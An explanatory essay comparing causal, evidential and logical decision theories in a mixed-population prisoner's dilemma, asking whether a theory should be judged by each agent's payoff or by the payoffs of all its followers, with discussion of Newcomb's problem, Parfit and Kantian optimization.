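# Judging a decision theory by each agent or by the whole population when payoffs depend on the mix of agents

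## The question and the terms needed to state it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A decision theory is a particular rule for choosing. Philosophers have mostly tested such rules by imagining a single agent facing a single problem. But many agents may follow the same rule, and when they interact, each one's payoff depends on which rules the others follow. The rule that is best for all its followers together can then differ from the choice that is best for each follower alone.

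### Ninety-nine cooperators to one defector

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither learns the other's choice before making its own. An agent's payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 5 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 6 | 1 |

Two cooperators get 5 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The numbers measure how much an agent values each outcome, and every agent values only its own payoff.

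In a large population, agents are paired at random, and each pair plays once. Ninety-nine per cent of the agents follow a logical decision theory (LDT), one of a family of rules under which agents who reason alike expect to choose alike, and they cooperate. The other 1% follow causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent considers only what its own act causes, and they defect. All the agents know these proportions, but none knows which theory its partner follows. No agent meets the same partner again, and no reputation carries over from one game to another.

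Whatever an agent does, it has a 99% chance of drawing a cooperator and a 1% chance of drawing a defector. The averages are therefore:

- for a cooperator, 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.95
- for a defector, 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95

The defectors earn one point more, even though both sorts of agent face the same payoffs and the same odds, and no agent can read another's mind. Ranking the two rules by what their followers earn in this population therefore puts the defectors' rule first.

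Comparing whole populations reverses the ranking, since everyone would earn 5 if all cooperated and 1 if all defected. The mixed population averages 4.96 per head because nearly all of its members cooperate, and the defectors' 5.95 also depends on those cooperators.

Should a decision theory be judged by what it brings each agent, or by what it brings all who follow it? In the example, one LDT agent would have averaged 5.95 instead of 4.95 if it had defected while everyone else acted as they did, which seems to favor defecting. But if all the LDT agents had defected, each would have earned only 1. Both calculations are accepted, and the dispute is about which one should guide an agent's choice.

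### Expected value, dominance and equilibrium

The figures 4.95 and 5.95 are expected values: multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. No single game pays 4.95, since a cooperator gets either 5 or nothing, but over many games the average settles there. All the decision theories in dispute make use of this idea. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write the expected utility of an act *a* in a form that, leaving out a term for what the agent has observed, comes to

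EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(*o*) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent does *a*. Causal, evidential and logical decision theorists can all use this formula and differ only in how they interpret the hooked arrow, which depends on what they think an agent should suppose about the rest of the world when it imagines doing *a*.

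An agent can sometimes choose an act without using probabilities. One act *dominates* another if switching to it, with the rest of the world unchanged, sometimes makes the agent better off and never makes it worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates cooperation because it pays one point more in each column of the table, 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. An agent that accepts dominance as a guide can therefore defect without estimating how likely its partner is to cooperate.

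Much depends on how the words "while the rest of the world stays as it is" are read. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, sets out the causal theorists' version of the principle, which applies whenever the agent's choice cannot causally affect the state in question. A partner's choice in another room meets that condition. LDT's supporters question whether causal independence is enough when the partner may be following the same reasoning.

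A related idea in game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches alone from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, while a player who switches alone from mutual cooperation to defection rises from 5 to 6. An equilibrium can thus be worse for every player than some other outcome, because the definition doesn't consider how well the players do together. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that the search for a Nash equilibrium involves the same step as causal decision theory, in which the agent considers its own options while holding the opponent's action fixed.

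### Newcomb's problem and the rules for choosing

The standard case for telling these rules apart is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Nothing the agent does afterward can change what is in the box.

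**Causal decision theory** is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. A *causal agent* assigns some probability *p* to the opaque box being full, and it uses the same *p* for both options because its act has no effect on the contents. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the causal agent takes both whatever *p* is. The predictor generally predicts this, so causal agents average only $11,000. Causal theorists accept the figure and reply, in Yudkowsky's account of their position, that the predictor has decided to reward irrationality.

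**Evidential decision theory** (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected value of that choice is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the predictor left the opaque one empty, so the expected value of that choice is $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box.

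An LDT agent also takes one box, but for a different reason. Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, summarizes the family as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." The predictor made her forecast by working out what the agent's decision procedure would do. In effect, that procedure runs twice, once in the predictor's model and once in the agent, and the LDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output in both places. The million is probably there if the output is "one box" and probably absent if it is "both". The expected payoffs are therefore the same as the evidential agent's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

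Newcomb's problem does not separate EDT from LDT, then, and it takes a different case to do so. Topper describes a world in which smoking does no harm, but a certain gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer. Three quarters of smokers carry the gene and a tenth of non-smokers do. Of the carriers 80% develop cancer, and of everyone else 20%. Cancer costs 100 units of utility and smoking brings 5. An evidential agent works out that, given that it smokes, its chance of cancer is 65%, for an expected utility of −60; given that it abstains, the chance is 26%, for −26. It abstains, although abstaining protects it from nothing. A causal agent smokes, and so does an LDT agent. The gene is not a copy or a model of anyone's decision procedure, so the LDT agent has no reason to imagine the gene changing along with its choice. (Some philosophers have refined EDT so that its followers would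 smoke too. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, the same refinements lead them to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

LDT has its own difficulty. To compare its options, an LDT agent must work out what would follow if a fixed mathematical procedure gave an output that it does not give, and must know what else in the world would change along with that output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the second task, working out such dependencies from observation, as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The prisoner's dilemma above avoids this task by stipulating that the LDT agents all run one procedure on one problem and the causal agents run another.

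### How TDT, UDT and FDT are related

LDT is a family of theories whose main members differ in ways that matter for some problems. *Timeless decision theory* (TDT), which Yudkowsky published in 2010, extends CDT's causal diagrams so that a diagram can represent several physical systems carrying out the same computation. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's work in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares presented their version as *functional decision theory* (FDT) in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares presented it to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. MacAskill remarks in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many in the online "rationality community" take FDT and its variants very seriously, but that academic decision theorists do not.

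*Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (riceissa, 2019) sorts the theories by what an agent chooses and by how it uses its observations. A TDT agent chooses an act after updating on what it has seen, as causal and evidential agents do. UDT and FDT agents do not update in this way. They look for the best response to an observation, judged from a standpoint that does not take that observation as given. In later versions of these theories, agents choose a whole *policy*, which assigns an act to every observation they might make.

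In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A causal or evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000, because agents disposed to take it rarely find the second box full.

The gap between UDT and FDT is narrower and more technical. FDT uses diagrams of what depends on what. Wei Dai instead favours treating "my source code outputs this act" as an uncertain logical statement and conditioning on it, much as an evidential agent conditions on its act. He calls this approach simpler and more elegant in a comment on riceissa's post, and says he knows of no compelling argument for the diagrams.

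None of this affects the prisoner's dilemma above, because its agents observe nothing about their partners before choosing. They have nothing to update on, and a policy amounts to a single act. The label "LDT agent" can therefore cover a follower of any of these theories.

A policy, like an act, belongs to one agent, and one can ask of either whether it is best for the agent that adopts it or for everyone who adopts it. The choice between assessing acts and assessing policies therefore leaves the question about populations open. Some hold that updateless theories assess policies while CDT and EDT assess acts, so the two camps are answering different questions. The LessWrong essay *coherent care* describes that view in order to oppose it.

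### Types, shares and random matching

A *type* consists of all the agents in a population that use the same decision procedure. Topper's simulated populations contain FDT agents and simple "Cooperators", who cooperate with everyone and do no reasoning. These two groups would be different types even in a game where both cooperated. However, he lets his "Defectors" stand in for causal agents, since a causal agent defects in any single prisoner's dilemma.

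The *share* of the LDT type, *x*, is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, which is 0.99 in the example. *Random matching* means that every agent, whatever its own type, has probability *x* of drawing an LDT partner. In a finite population this is only approximately true, because no agent can draw itself. Among 1,000 agents, an LDT agent has 999 possible partners, of which 989 are LDT agents, while a causal agent has 990 LDT agents among its 999. The discrepancy shrinks as the population grows, which is the reason for making the population large. Topper's agents also meet at random, but unlike the agents in the example, each receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time.

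Random matching makes the partner's *type* independent of one's own, but the partner's *choice* is not independent in every sense, and the two types of agent estimate the chance of cooperation differently. A causal agent takes the chance of a cooperative partner to be 99% whether it cooperates or defects. An LDT agent thinks that if its procedure output "defect", the other LDT agents would defect too, and the chance would be zero.

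As tests of decision theories, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ in whether an agent's average payoff depends on the mix of agents. Suppose a whole population faces Newcomb's problem, each agent with its own predictor. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, whether one-boxers make up 1% or 99% of the population. According to Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how good it is for the agent. Causal theorists reject that standard, but one can at least apply it to Newcomb's problem without knowing who else is playing. Applying it to the prisoner's dilemma requires knowing the mix, because a defector averages 5.95 when *x* is 0.99 and 1 when *x* is zero. An LDT agent that cooperates earns more than the defectors in an all-defecting population but less than the defectors in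 its own.

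## Why identical agents may cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma

The LDT agents in the example cooperate even though defection dominates. Their reasoning is easiest to follow when neither player has any doubt about the other, so suppose that two copies of one deterministic computer program play a single round. Each copy runs on its own machine, receives the same description of the game and values only its own payoff. The argument for cooperating goes:

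1. Both copies run the same program on the same input, so they give the same output.
2. Either both cooperate, then, or both defect.
3. Mutual cooperation pays each copy 5, and mutual defection pays each copy 1.
4. So each copy should cooperate.

The argument for cooperating does not require either copy to care about the other's payoff. The copies cannot reach the outcomes worth 6 and 0, because those would require them to choose differently. Yet the dominance argument for defecting depends on those outcomes, since each of its two comparisons includes one of them.

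### Reasoning alike without being copies

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, made a similar argument about people. In a column dated June 1983, he described writing to twenty friends and asking each to answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) once, without consulting anyone. The answer would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each game, two cooperators would earn $3 each, two defectors would earn $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would earn $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Each person would collect $57 in total if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

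Hofstadter wanted his friends to notice that reasoning alone was supposed to settle the answer. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the problem in the letter also has one correct answer, all rational players will find it, so they will all cooperate or all defect, and each does better if all cooperate than if all defect. He called players who reason this way "superrational". To his surprise, five of the first seven replies he reports were defections, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin.

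His friends were not copies of one another, so his argument also needs the premise that rational people reason alike. Isaac King relies on the same premise in *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), where he argues that two rational players in a symmetric game must make the same choice. A commenter objected that rational agents can run quite different algorithms, and that mutual defection is also symmetric. The commenter then imagined a copy of King's agent with one added instruction, to defect whenever it meets the original. This altered agent would exploit the original when they met and act exactly like it everywhere else. King answered that the players can inspect each other's programs, so his agent would see the instruction and defect as well. His answer makes cooperation depend on reading the partner's program, which is a different reason to cooperate from knowing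 that the partner is a copy.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld separates rationality from similarity by imagining two versions of Hofstadter's letter to the participants. Hofstadter tells them in one version that they are all highly rational, and in the other that they all think about odd problems like this one in similar ways. The twin argument requires only similarity, so it would also apply to players who shared the same irrational habits.

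### The causal reply

Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected, told Hofstadter that he had lost sleep looking for a justification for cooperating. He found none, because his choice would not affect anyone else's and he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, defended the same reply with a different version of the game. Each prisoner may take $1,000 for himself, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his thousand behind. The running example has the same structure. An agent that defects takes 1 for itself, an agent that cooperates gives its partner 5, and the payoff of 6 is the sum of the two. Each player's larger prize thus depends on what someone in the same position does, much as the million in Newcomb's problem depends on what a predictor's model of the agent does. Lewis concluded that the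 dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. (José Luis Bermúdez later challenged this, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended it.)

Lewis would defect no matter how alike the players are or how certain they are of choosing alike, because a player's own choice doesn't affect whether he receives the larger prize. He can therefore accept the first three steps of the twin argument but deny that the fourth follows. If both copies cooperate and collect 5, then on Lewis's view each passed up 6, because its partner cooperated and it could not have changed that. Defenders of the twin argument reply that 6 was never available, because a program that output "defect" would have done so on both machines. Leslie (1991) developed Lewis's points in this direction, using the term "quasi-causing" for cases where an agent ensures something through a perfect double. He held that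 quasi-causing is not true causation but guarantees results just as well.

A causal agent that is certain its copy will defect values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1, which is awkward because no copy that cooperated would receive 0. A causal theorist can answer that an agent should compare its options with the partner's defection held fixed, and that cooperating would then earn 0. Watching pairs of copies play would not settle the disagreement, because both camps already expect cooperating pairs to earn 5 each and defecting pairs to earn 1 each.

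### How evidential and LDT agents each get there

An evidential agent expects a payoff of 5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because its copy is certain to make the same choice.

An LDT agent gets the same two numbers by working out what would happen if its program gave each output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their FDT agent as asking how the reasoning it shares with its twin should conclude. Both twins act on whatever conclusion that reasoning reaches.

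Oesterheld gives two justifications for cooperating in Hofstadter's game: a participant who cooperates makes it more likely that the others do, and the participant's choice determines what the rational choice is for everyone. Hofstadter's wording is closer to the second. In a passage that *Hofstadter's Superrationality* reproduces, he says that his argument expresses faith that reasoning is universal among rational thinkers, and does not endorse "any mystical kind of causality". Which justification an agent uses makes no difference for exact copies, but it can for imperfect copies.

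### From one copy to a share of the population

In the mixed population, an LDT agent draws another LDT agent with probability *x* and a causal agent otherwise. If its procedure outputs "cooperate", it gets 5 from each LDT partner and nothing from each causal one, for an average of 5*x*. If its procedure outputs "defect", every partner defects, and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates when 5*x* is greater than 1, which is to say when

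*x* > 1/5

When *x* is 0.99, LDT agents cooperate because they expect 4.95 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. When *x* is 0.1, cooperating would earn them only 0.5, so they defect along with everyone else. Causal agents earn 5.95 when *x* is 0.99, but an LDT agent doesn't consider that payoff because it does not suppose that its procedure could defect while its copies cooperated.

Lewis derived a more general threshold for evidential reasoning. It applies to the average of two probabilities the agent assigns, one that its partner will match it if it cooperates and the other that its partner will match it if it defects. Cooperation has the higher expected value when this average is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is what an agent gains by defecting divided by what it gains from its partner's cooperation. With Lewis's dollar amounts, *r* is 1/1,000 and the threshold is 0.5005, barely above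 chance. In the running example, *r* is 1/5 and the threshold is 0.6. A cooperating LDT agent's partner matches it with probability *x*, and a defecting one's partner matches it with certainty, so the average is (*x* + 1)/2, which is above 0.6 exactly when *x* is above 1/5, as in the LDT calculation. King works out a threshold of 75% for prison terms of zero, one, two and three years, where a player saves one year by defecting and two by having a cooperative partner. The partner can therefore be far from a perfect copy if the agent gains enough from its cooperation.

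Could the LDT agents do better by randomising? Suppose their procedure cooperates with probability *q*, each agent using its own source of chance. An LDT agent then averages 1 + 4*q* against another LDT agent and 1 − *q* against a causal agent. Weighting these by *x* and 1 − *x* gives

1 + *q*(5*x* − 1)

When *x* is above 1/5, every increase in *q* raises the average, so the best value is *q* = 1. When *x* is below 1/5, the best value is *q* = 0, and at exactly 1/5 all values do equally well. The results are the same if the copies share one source of chance and so always act alike, because the average against a copy is still 1 + 4*q*.

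This result depends on the payoffs. If a defector got 12 from a cooperator instead of 6, two copies that randomized independently would do best by each cooperating with probability 5/6. They would average about 5.17, compared with 5 if both always cooperated, because when only one defected, it would gain more than the other lost relative to mutual cooperation.

### Agents that are only nearly alike

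The example assumes that all LDT agents run the same procedure. Real agents would at best approximate an ideal theory, each in its own way. Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that this is enough to make some of them defect.

One agent might estimate expected values by random sampling and another by rules of thumb, or one might have more computing power. Each tries to do what the ideal updateless theory would recommend, and each succeeds with some probability. Each agent's approximation depends on the ideal theory, and its act depends on its approximation. Neither approximation depends on the other, so an agent that chooses as if fixing the output of its own approximation has no influence on its partner, and defection dominates once more. Kollin describes this way of choosing as the causal version of an updateless theory, although the dependence it tracks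 is logical, not physical.

The other version uses conditional probabilities, as Wei Dai prefers. An agent following it treats its own output as evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore of what its partner will do. Suppose the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and each approximation follows the ideal 90% of the time. The two approximations then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cooperating is worth 0.82 × 5 = 4.1 and defecting is worth 0.18 × 6 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.9, so the agent cooperates. An agent following the causal version puts the chance that its partner cooperates at 50% whichever act it chooses. It values cooperating at 2.5 and defecting at 3.5, so it defects.

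Kollin criticizes a remark by Levinstein and Soares that an FDT agent cooperates because the other player runs its algorithm or "a close approximation" of it. He finds no explanation of why an approximation would be enough.

One could reply that two agents might happen to use the same approximation. If *x* in the earlier calculation is the chance that they do, it would have to exceed 1/5 with these payoffs. With Lewis's dollar amounts, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough. Kollin thinks the chance is too small to help, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference makes two algorithms distinct.

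He also considers agents that approximate the theory only on hard problems and follow it exactly on simple ones, such as a standard prisoner's dilemma. He answers that these agents would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in exactly the same place. He treats an algorithm as the table of what it recommends in every situation, so agents that disagreed about even one situation would be running different algorithms.

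That is a demanding standard. To play this game, an agent needs to know what its partner's procedure outputs in it, and a disagreement about some unrelated problem need not matter. King similarly says that a replica with different hair is still a replica for this purpose if it decides prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. A commenter on Kollin's essay likewise objects that the entries in such diagrams are practical models of what happens when an agent decides, and that agents with different concerns may draw them differently. Kollin's argument is therefore strongest against an LDT agent that counts only exact copies of its complete algorithm. But a supporter of LDT who wants to count near-copies must explain which differences to ignore, which leads back to the open problem, acknowledged by Yudkowsky and Soares, of working out what else changes when a procedure's output changes.

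The conditional version doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Kollin grants that agents with too little computing power may fail to take the correlation into account. Two developers might also start their systems from slightly different principles, and the systems might then diverge so much that their choices hardly correlate.

### Blue rooms and red rooms

Even agents that run the same program can receive different inputs. Suppose a population consists entirely of LDT agents, 99% of whom wake in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. All of them know these proportions, but none can see its partner's room. Could the agents in the red rooms defect?

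If all the agents cooperate, each gets 5. If only those in red rooms defect, they average 5.95 and the agents in blue rooms average 4.95, the same as the causal and LDT agents in the running example. The blue majority still has good reason to cooperate, since it would get only 1 if it defected too. An agent that treats the program's output for "red" as separate from its output for "blue" will defect in a red room, because it expects only 1% of its partners to match its choice, far below the threshold of 1/5.

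Colour alone can't justify this. Suppose there were ten colours, each with a tenth of the agents. An agent that treated its own colour as a separate case would find that only a tenth of its partners shared it, and would defect. Agents in the other rooms could reason the same way, and everyone would end up with 1. The problem would be even more extreme if every agent had its own serial number, because each could then regard itself as a minority of one. When every group can use the same argument, the groups' choices are not independent. The red minority is in a different position because the agents in blue rooms cannot copy its reasoning. They know that they are too numerous to gain by defecting.

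The answer also depends on which logical decision theory the agents follow. A TDT agent updates on the colour of its room, so it can use the argument for defecting in red. An updateless agent weighs its policies as if it still had a 99% chance of a blue room and a 1% chance of a red one. Defecting only in red is worth 0.99 × 4.95 + 0.01 × 5.95, or 4.96, while always cooperating is worth 5. The updateless agent therefore cooperates even in a red room, where defecting with the rest of the minority would have brought it 0.95 more. However, if its starting beliefs already included the colour of its red room, it would never have considered a blue room possible, and it could defect with the rest of the red minority despite being updateless.

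Defecting agents in red rooms do well, as the causal agents do, because they are few and the majority's choice does not depend on theirs. LDT agents in red rooms would cooperate if they made up 99% of the population, whereas causal agents would still defect.

### Agents unsure of their own type

So far every agent has known which procedure it runs. People, however, cannot look up their own source code. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai lists how they should reason about such correlations as a problem that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved. An agent in the running example might likewise be unsure whether it is the LDT type or the causal type.

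Doubt about its own type makes no difference to a causal agent, because defecting earns it one more point whichever type it is. The doubt matters to an agent that reasons as LDT agents do but suspects that its choice may not be tied to theirs. Let *c* be the probability it assigns to being the LDT type. The chance that a partner's choice is tied to its own is then *c* × *x* instead of *x*, and it should cooperate when *c* × *x* is above 1/5. If *x* is 0.99, it should cooperate when *c* is above about 0.2.

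Evidential reasoning adds a complication when an agent is unsure whether it is an LDT agent or a causal agent. If it assumes that LDT agents cooperate and causal agents defect, it will treat its own choice as evidence of its type. If it defects, it will conclude that it is a causal agent with a 99% chance of a cooperative partner, and expect 5.95. If it cooperates, it will conclude that it is an LDT agent and expect 4.95, so defecting looks better. But if the LDT agents are equally unsure and reason the same way, they will all defect, contrary to the agent's assumption. Then 99% of defectors will be LDT agents, so defecting will not be evidence of being a causal agent, and every defector will meet another defector and get 1.

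## What it can mean for a decision theory to do best

In the running example, LDT agents cooperate because they compare 4.95 with 1, while causal agents defect because they compare 5.95 with 4.95. Both types calculate correctly, but they judge the choice by different standards.

### The standards applied to the example

A choice is *per-agent optimal* if no agent could do better by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stays the same. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice meets this standard. A choice is *type-level optimal* if the members of a type could not get a higher average payoff by all switching to another choice while the other types act as before. A rule is *whole-population optimal* if no other rule would give the population a higher average payoff when everyone follows it. Type-level and whole-population optimality are both forms of *population-level optimality*.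 A type's *relative score* is how much it earns compared with another type in the same population.

| Standard | Comparison | Payoffs | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-agent optimality | One LDT agent switches to defection alone | That agent goes from 4.95 to 5.95 | Defecting |
| Type-level optimality | All LDT agents switch to defection | Each goes from 4.95 to 1 | Cooperating |
| Whole-population optimality | Everyone defects, instead of the present mix | The average goes from 4.96 to 1 | Cooperating |
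| Whole-population optimality | Everyone cooperates, or everyone defects | 5 against 1 | Cooperating |
| Relative score | LDT agents and causal agents in the present mix | 4.95 against 5.95 | Defecting |

The two population-level standards agree here but differ when LDT agents are rare. When *x* is 0.1 and the LDT agents cooperate, they average 0.5, the causal agents average 1.5, and the population averages 1.4. If the LDT agents defect, everyone gets 1. Each cooperator gives up 1 and adds 5 to its partner's payoff, so cooperation always raises the population's average, but at this *x* too little of the gain goes to LDT agents to offset what they give up. Defecting is therefore better by type-level optimality, while cooperating is still better by whole-population optimality.

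Type-level optimality does not rank one type above another either. In the 99-to-1 population, the causal agents satisfy it too, because they would drop from 5.95 to 5 if they all cooperated. In a population split evenly between the types, they would average 3.5 by defecting and 5 if they all cooperated. They would then fail type-level optimality, even though each of them would still be doing the best it could alone.

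A group of agents can improve its relative score while everyone becomes worse off. If all the LDT agents defected, they would close the one-point gap but each lose 3.95 points. Agents who value only their own payoffs have no reason to do this, though the gap matters where agents copy whichever type earns more.

### What each does and what we do

In moral philosophy, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) drew a similar distinction. Its main example is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person the aim that his own life go as well as possible. A person successfully follows a theory when he does the act, among those open to him, that best achieves the aims it gives him. Parfit calls a theory *directly individually self-defeating* when someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve those aims less well than if he had not. It is *directly collectively self-defeating* when, if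 all the members of a group successfully follow it, each person's aims are certain to be achieved less well than if none of them had.

The Self-interest Theory cannot be individually self-defeating, because following it means doing what is best for oneself. But it is collectively self-defeating in a prisoner's dilemma.

Parfit uses "we" to mean the members of some group, and whether CDT is collectively self-defeating depends on which group one picks. If everyone in the running example followed CDT, everyone would get 1, so CDT is collectively self-defeating for the whole population. It is not collectively self-defeating for the 1% who actually follow it, because they do better by all defecting than they would by all cooperating.

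Parfit imagines a group of people who all cooperate telling a group of egoists that they are better off, even in self-interested terms. The egoists answer that each cooperator is still doing worse than he could, and merely has the luck to live among others who act against their own interests. Parfit thinks both have a point: "We do better, but each does worse." (The causal agents in the 99-to-1 population share the cooperators' luck without paying for it.)

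Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory does not fail in its own terms. He separates a *universal* theory, which applies to everyone, from a *collective* theory, which is meant to succeed when everyone follows it. He thinks people confuse the two when they argue that whatever is rational for one person is rational for all, and that a theory of rationality must therefore work well when everyone follows it. If self-interested people had to choose a code to teach in schools, they would vote for some version of morality, but the Self-interest Theory is only about what one person should do. He adds that many bad theories do not fail in their own terms, so his defense does not show that defecting is rational.

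Parfit does hold moral theories to the collective standard. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Budolfson (2024) rejects that constraint and argues that every interesting form of normativity, including morality, sometimes defeats itself collectively. If he is right, CDT's rivals share the failing it shows in a population of causal agents.

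Per-agent and population-level standards can also give different verdicts when everyone wants the same thing. Parfit describes a game in which two people share one aim, and each can do (1), (2) or (3). The best outcome occurs if one does (2) and the other does (3), the second-best if both do (2), and the third-best if both do (1). Every other combination is bad. If both do (1), each is doing the best they can given the other's choice, although better outcomes exist. The best *common* choice is (2), which gives only the second-best outcome. Two copies that always act alike can't do better, because the best outcome requires them to act differently.

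### Kantian optimization

Roemer (2018) turns whole-population optimality into a rule for choosing a strategy. What he calls a Nash player asks which strategy is best for it, given what the others are playing. A Kantian player asks, "What is the single strategy I would most like all of us to play?" If *V* is a player's payoff in a symmetric game, a *simple Kantian equilibrium* is the strategy *s* that maximizes *V*(*s*, *s*, …, *s*). In the prisoner's dilemma, the Kantian compares the payoff of 5 when both players cooperate with the payoff of 1 when both defect, and so cooperates. Roemer attributes this to solidarity, which he distinguishes from altruism. Players acting in solidarity work together because that is the best way for each to reach its own goal.

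A more general version applies to games in which players choose amounts, such as how many fish to catch. A set of catches is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would want to multiply everyone's catch by the same factor. A Nash player deciding whether to fish 10% more considers its own extra fish, while a Kantian player imagines the whole fleet fishing 10% more and so takes the damage to the stock into account.

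Kantian players and LDT agents both cooperate in the 99-to-1 population, but for different reasons. An LDT agent considers what would happen if all the agents that share its procedure changed their choice, whereas a Kantian considers what would happen if everyone did, whether or not the others reason as it does. When LDT agents make up only a tenth of the population, they defect, while Kantians in the same position would still cooperate and earn half a point less. Consistent with this, *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that selection favors Nash players unless Kantians can identify whom they are facing.

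Agents who all aim at the highest total payoff have the same trouble with outsiders. *How Agent Neutral Principles Fail in Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that even a large group can do better as egoists who all defect than by pursuing this common aim, when a few outsiders do not share it. The proportion of outsiders required depends on the game. With the payoffs used here, a cooperating group does worse than a defecting one only if defectors make up more than four fifths of the population.

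### The case for judging the type

The argument for type-level optimality runs as follows:

1. A decision theory is a procedure for choosing.
2. The way to judge a procedure is by the results of adopting it.
3. Adopting a procedure settles what happens wherever it runs.
4. So the way to judge a decision theory is by how all its followers fare when they act on it.

A causal theorist can argue that a decision theory is only a standard for which acts are rational, however the agent arrives at them, and not a procedure for choosing. Philosophers often defend egoism this way. Someone who constantly tries to do what is best for himself will miss out on friendship and so end up worse off, but that shows only that egoism is a poor guide to deliberation. It could still be right about which acts are best for him.

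Fullhart (2023) points out in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that this defense does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, though he goes on to defend self-defeating theories. Causal agents who all defect get 1 each without having deliberated badly, because defecting is exactly the act that is rational under CDT. Treating the theory as a standard instead of a procedure does not change that result, but whether the result is a fault remains open.

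The step from "best to adopt" to "correct" is more open to objection. As Darwall (2022) explains, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that agents should accept "constrained maximization", which tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and to maximize their own utility everywhere else. Gauthier then openly inferred that this theory is correct, and not merely beneficial to believe.

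But an agent can benefit from adopting a theory for reasons unrelated to the theory's advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who punishes agents that use FDT by offering them only bad options, while offering causal agents great ones. An engineer who wanted her agent to do well there would be wise not to build one that uses FDT. One of his commenters replied that no decision theory could solve this problem, since an agent's choices cannot change which theory it began with, so the case should not count against FDT. LDT's supporters generally exclude such problems as unfair. The prisoner's dilemma is different because a population of causal agents does badly when its members defect on each other, without anyone punishing them for their theory.

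Schwarz also thinks that one can get the benefits of cooperation without giving up CDT, by changing what agents care about. An agent that valued its partner's payoff as much as its own would value mutual cooperation at 10 and exploiting a cooperator at 6. Against a defector, it would value cooperating at 6 and defecting at 2. Cooperation would then dominate, so causal agents with these values would cooperate. Judging decision theories by their results therefore does not single out LDT.

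Another commenter objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, which leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. That objection seems right for the running example, where agents value only their own payoffs by stipulation, so an agent that cares about its partner is playing a different game. But someone deciding what kind of agent to build can choose one that cares about its partner.

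The remaining claim is that adopting a procedure settles what happens wherever it runs. In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, this can extend to whether the agent was ever born. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance he would never have been born. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children and be miserable. A causal agent treats its own birth as settled, so it does not have children and avoids the misery.

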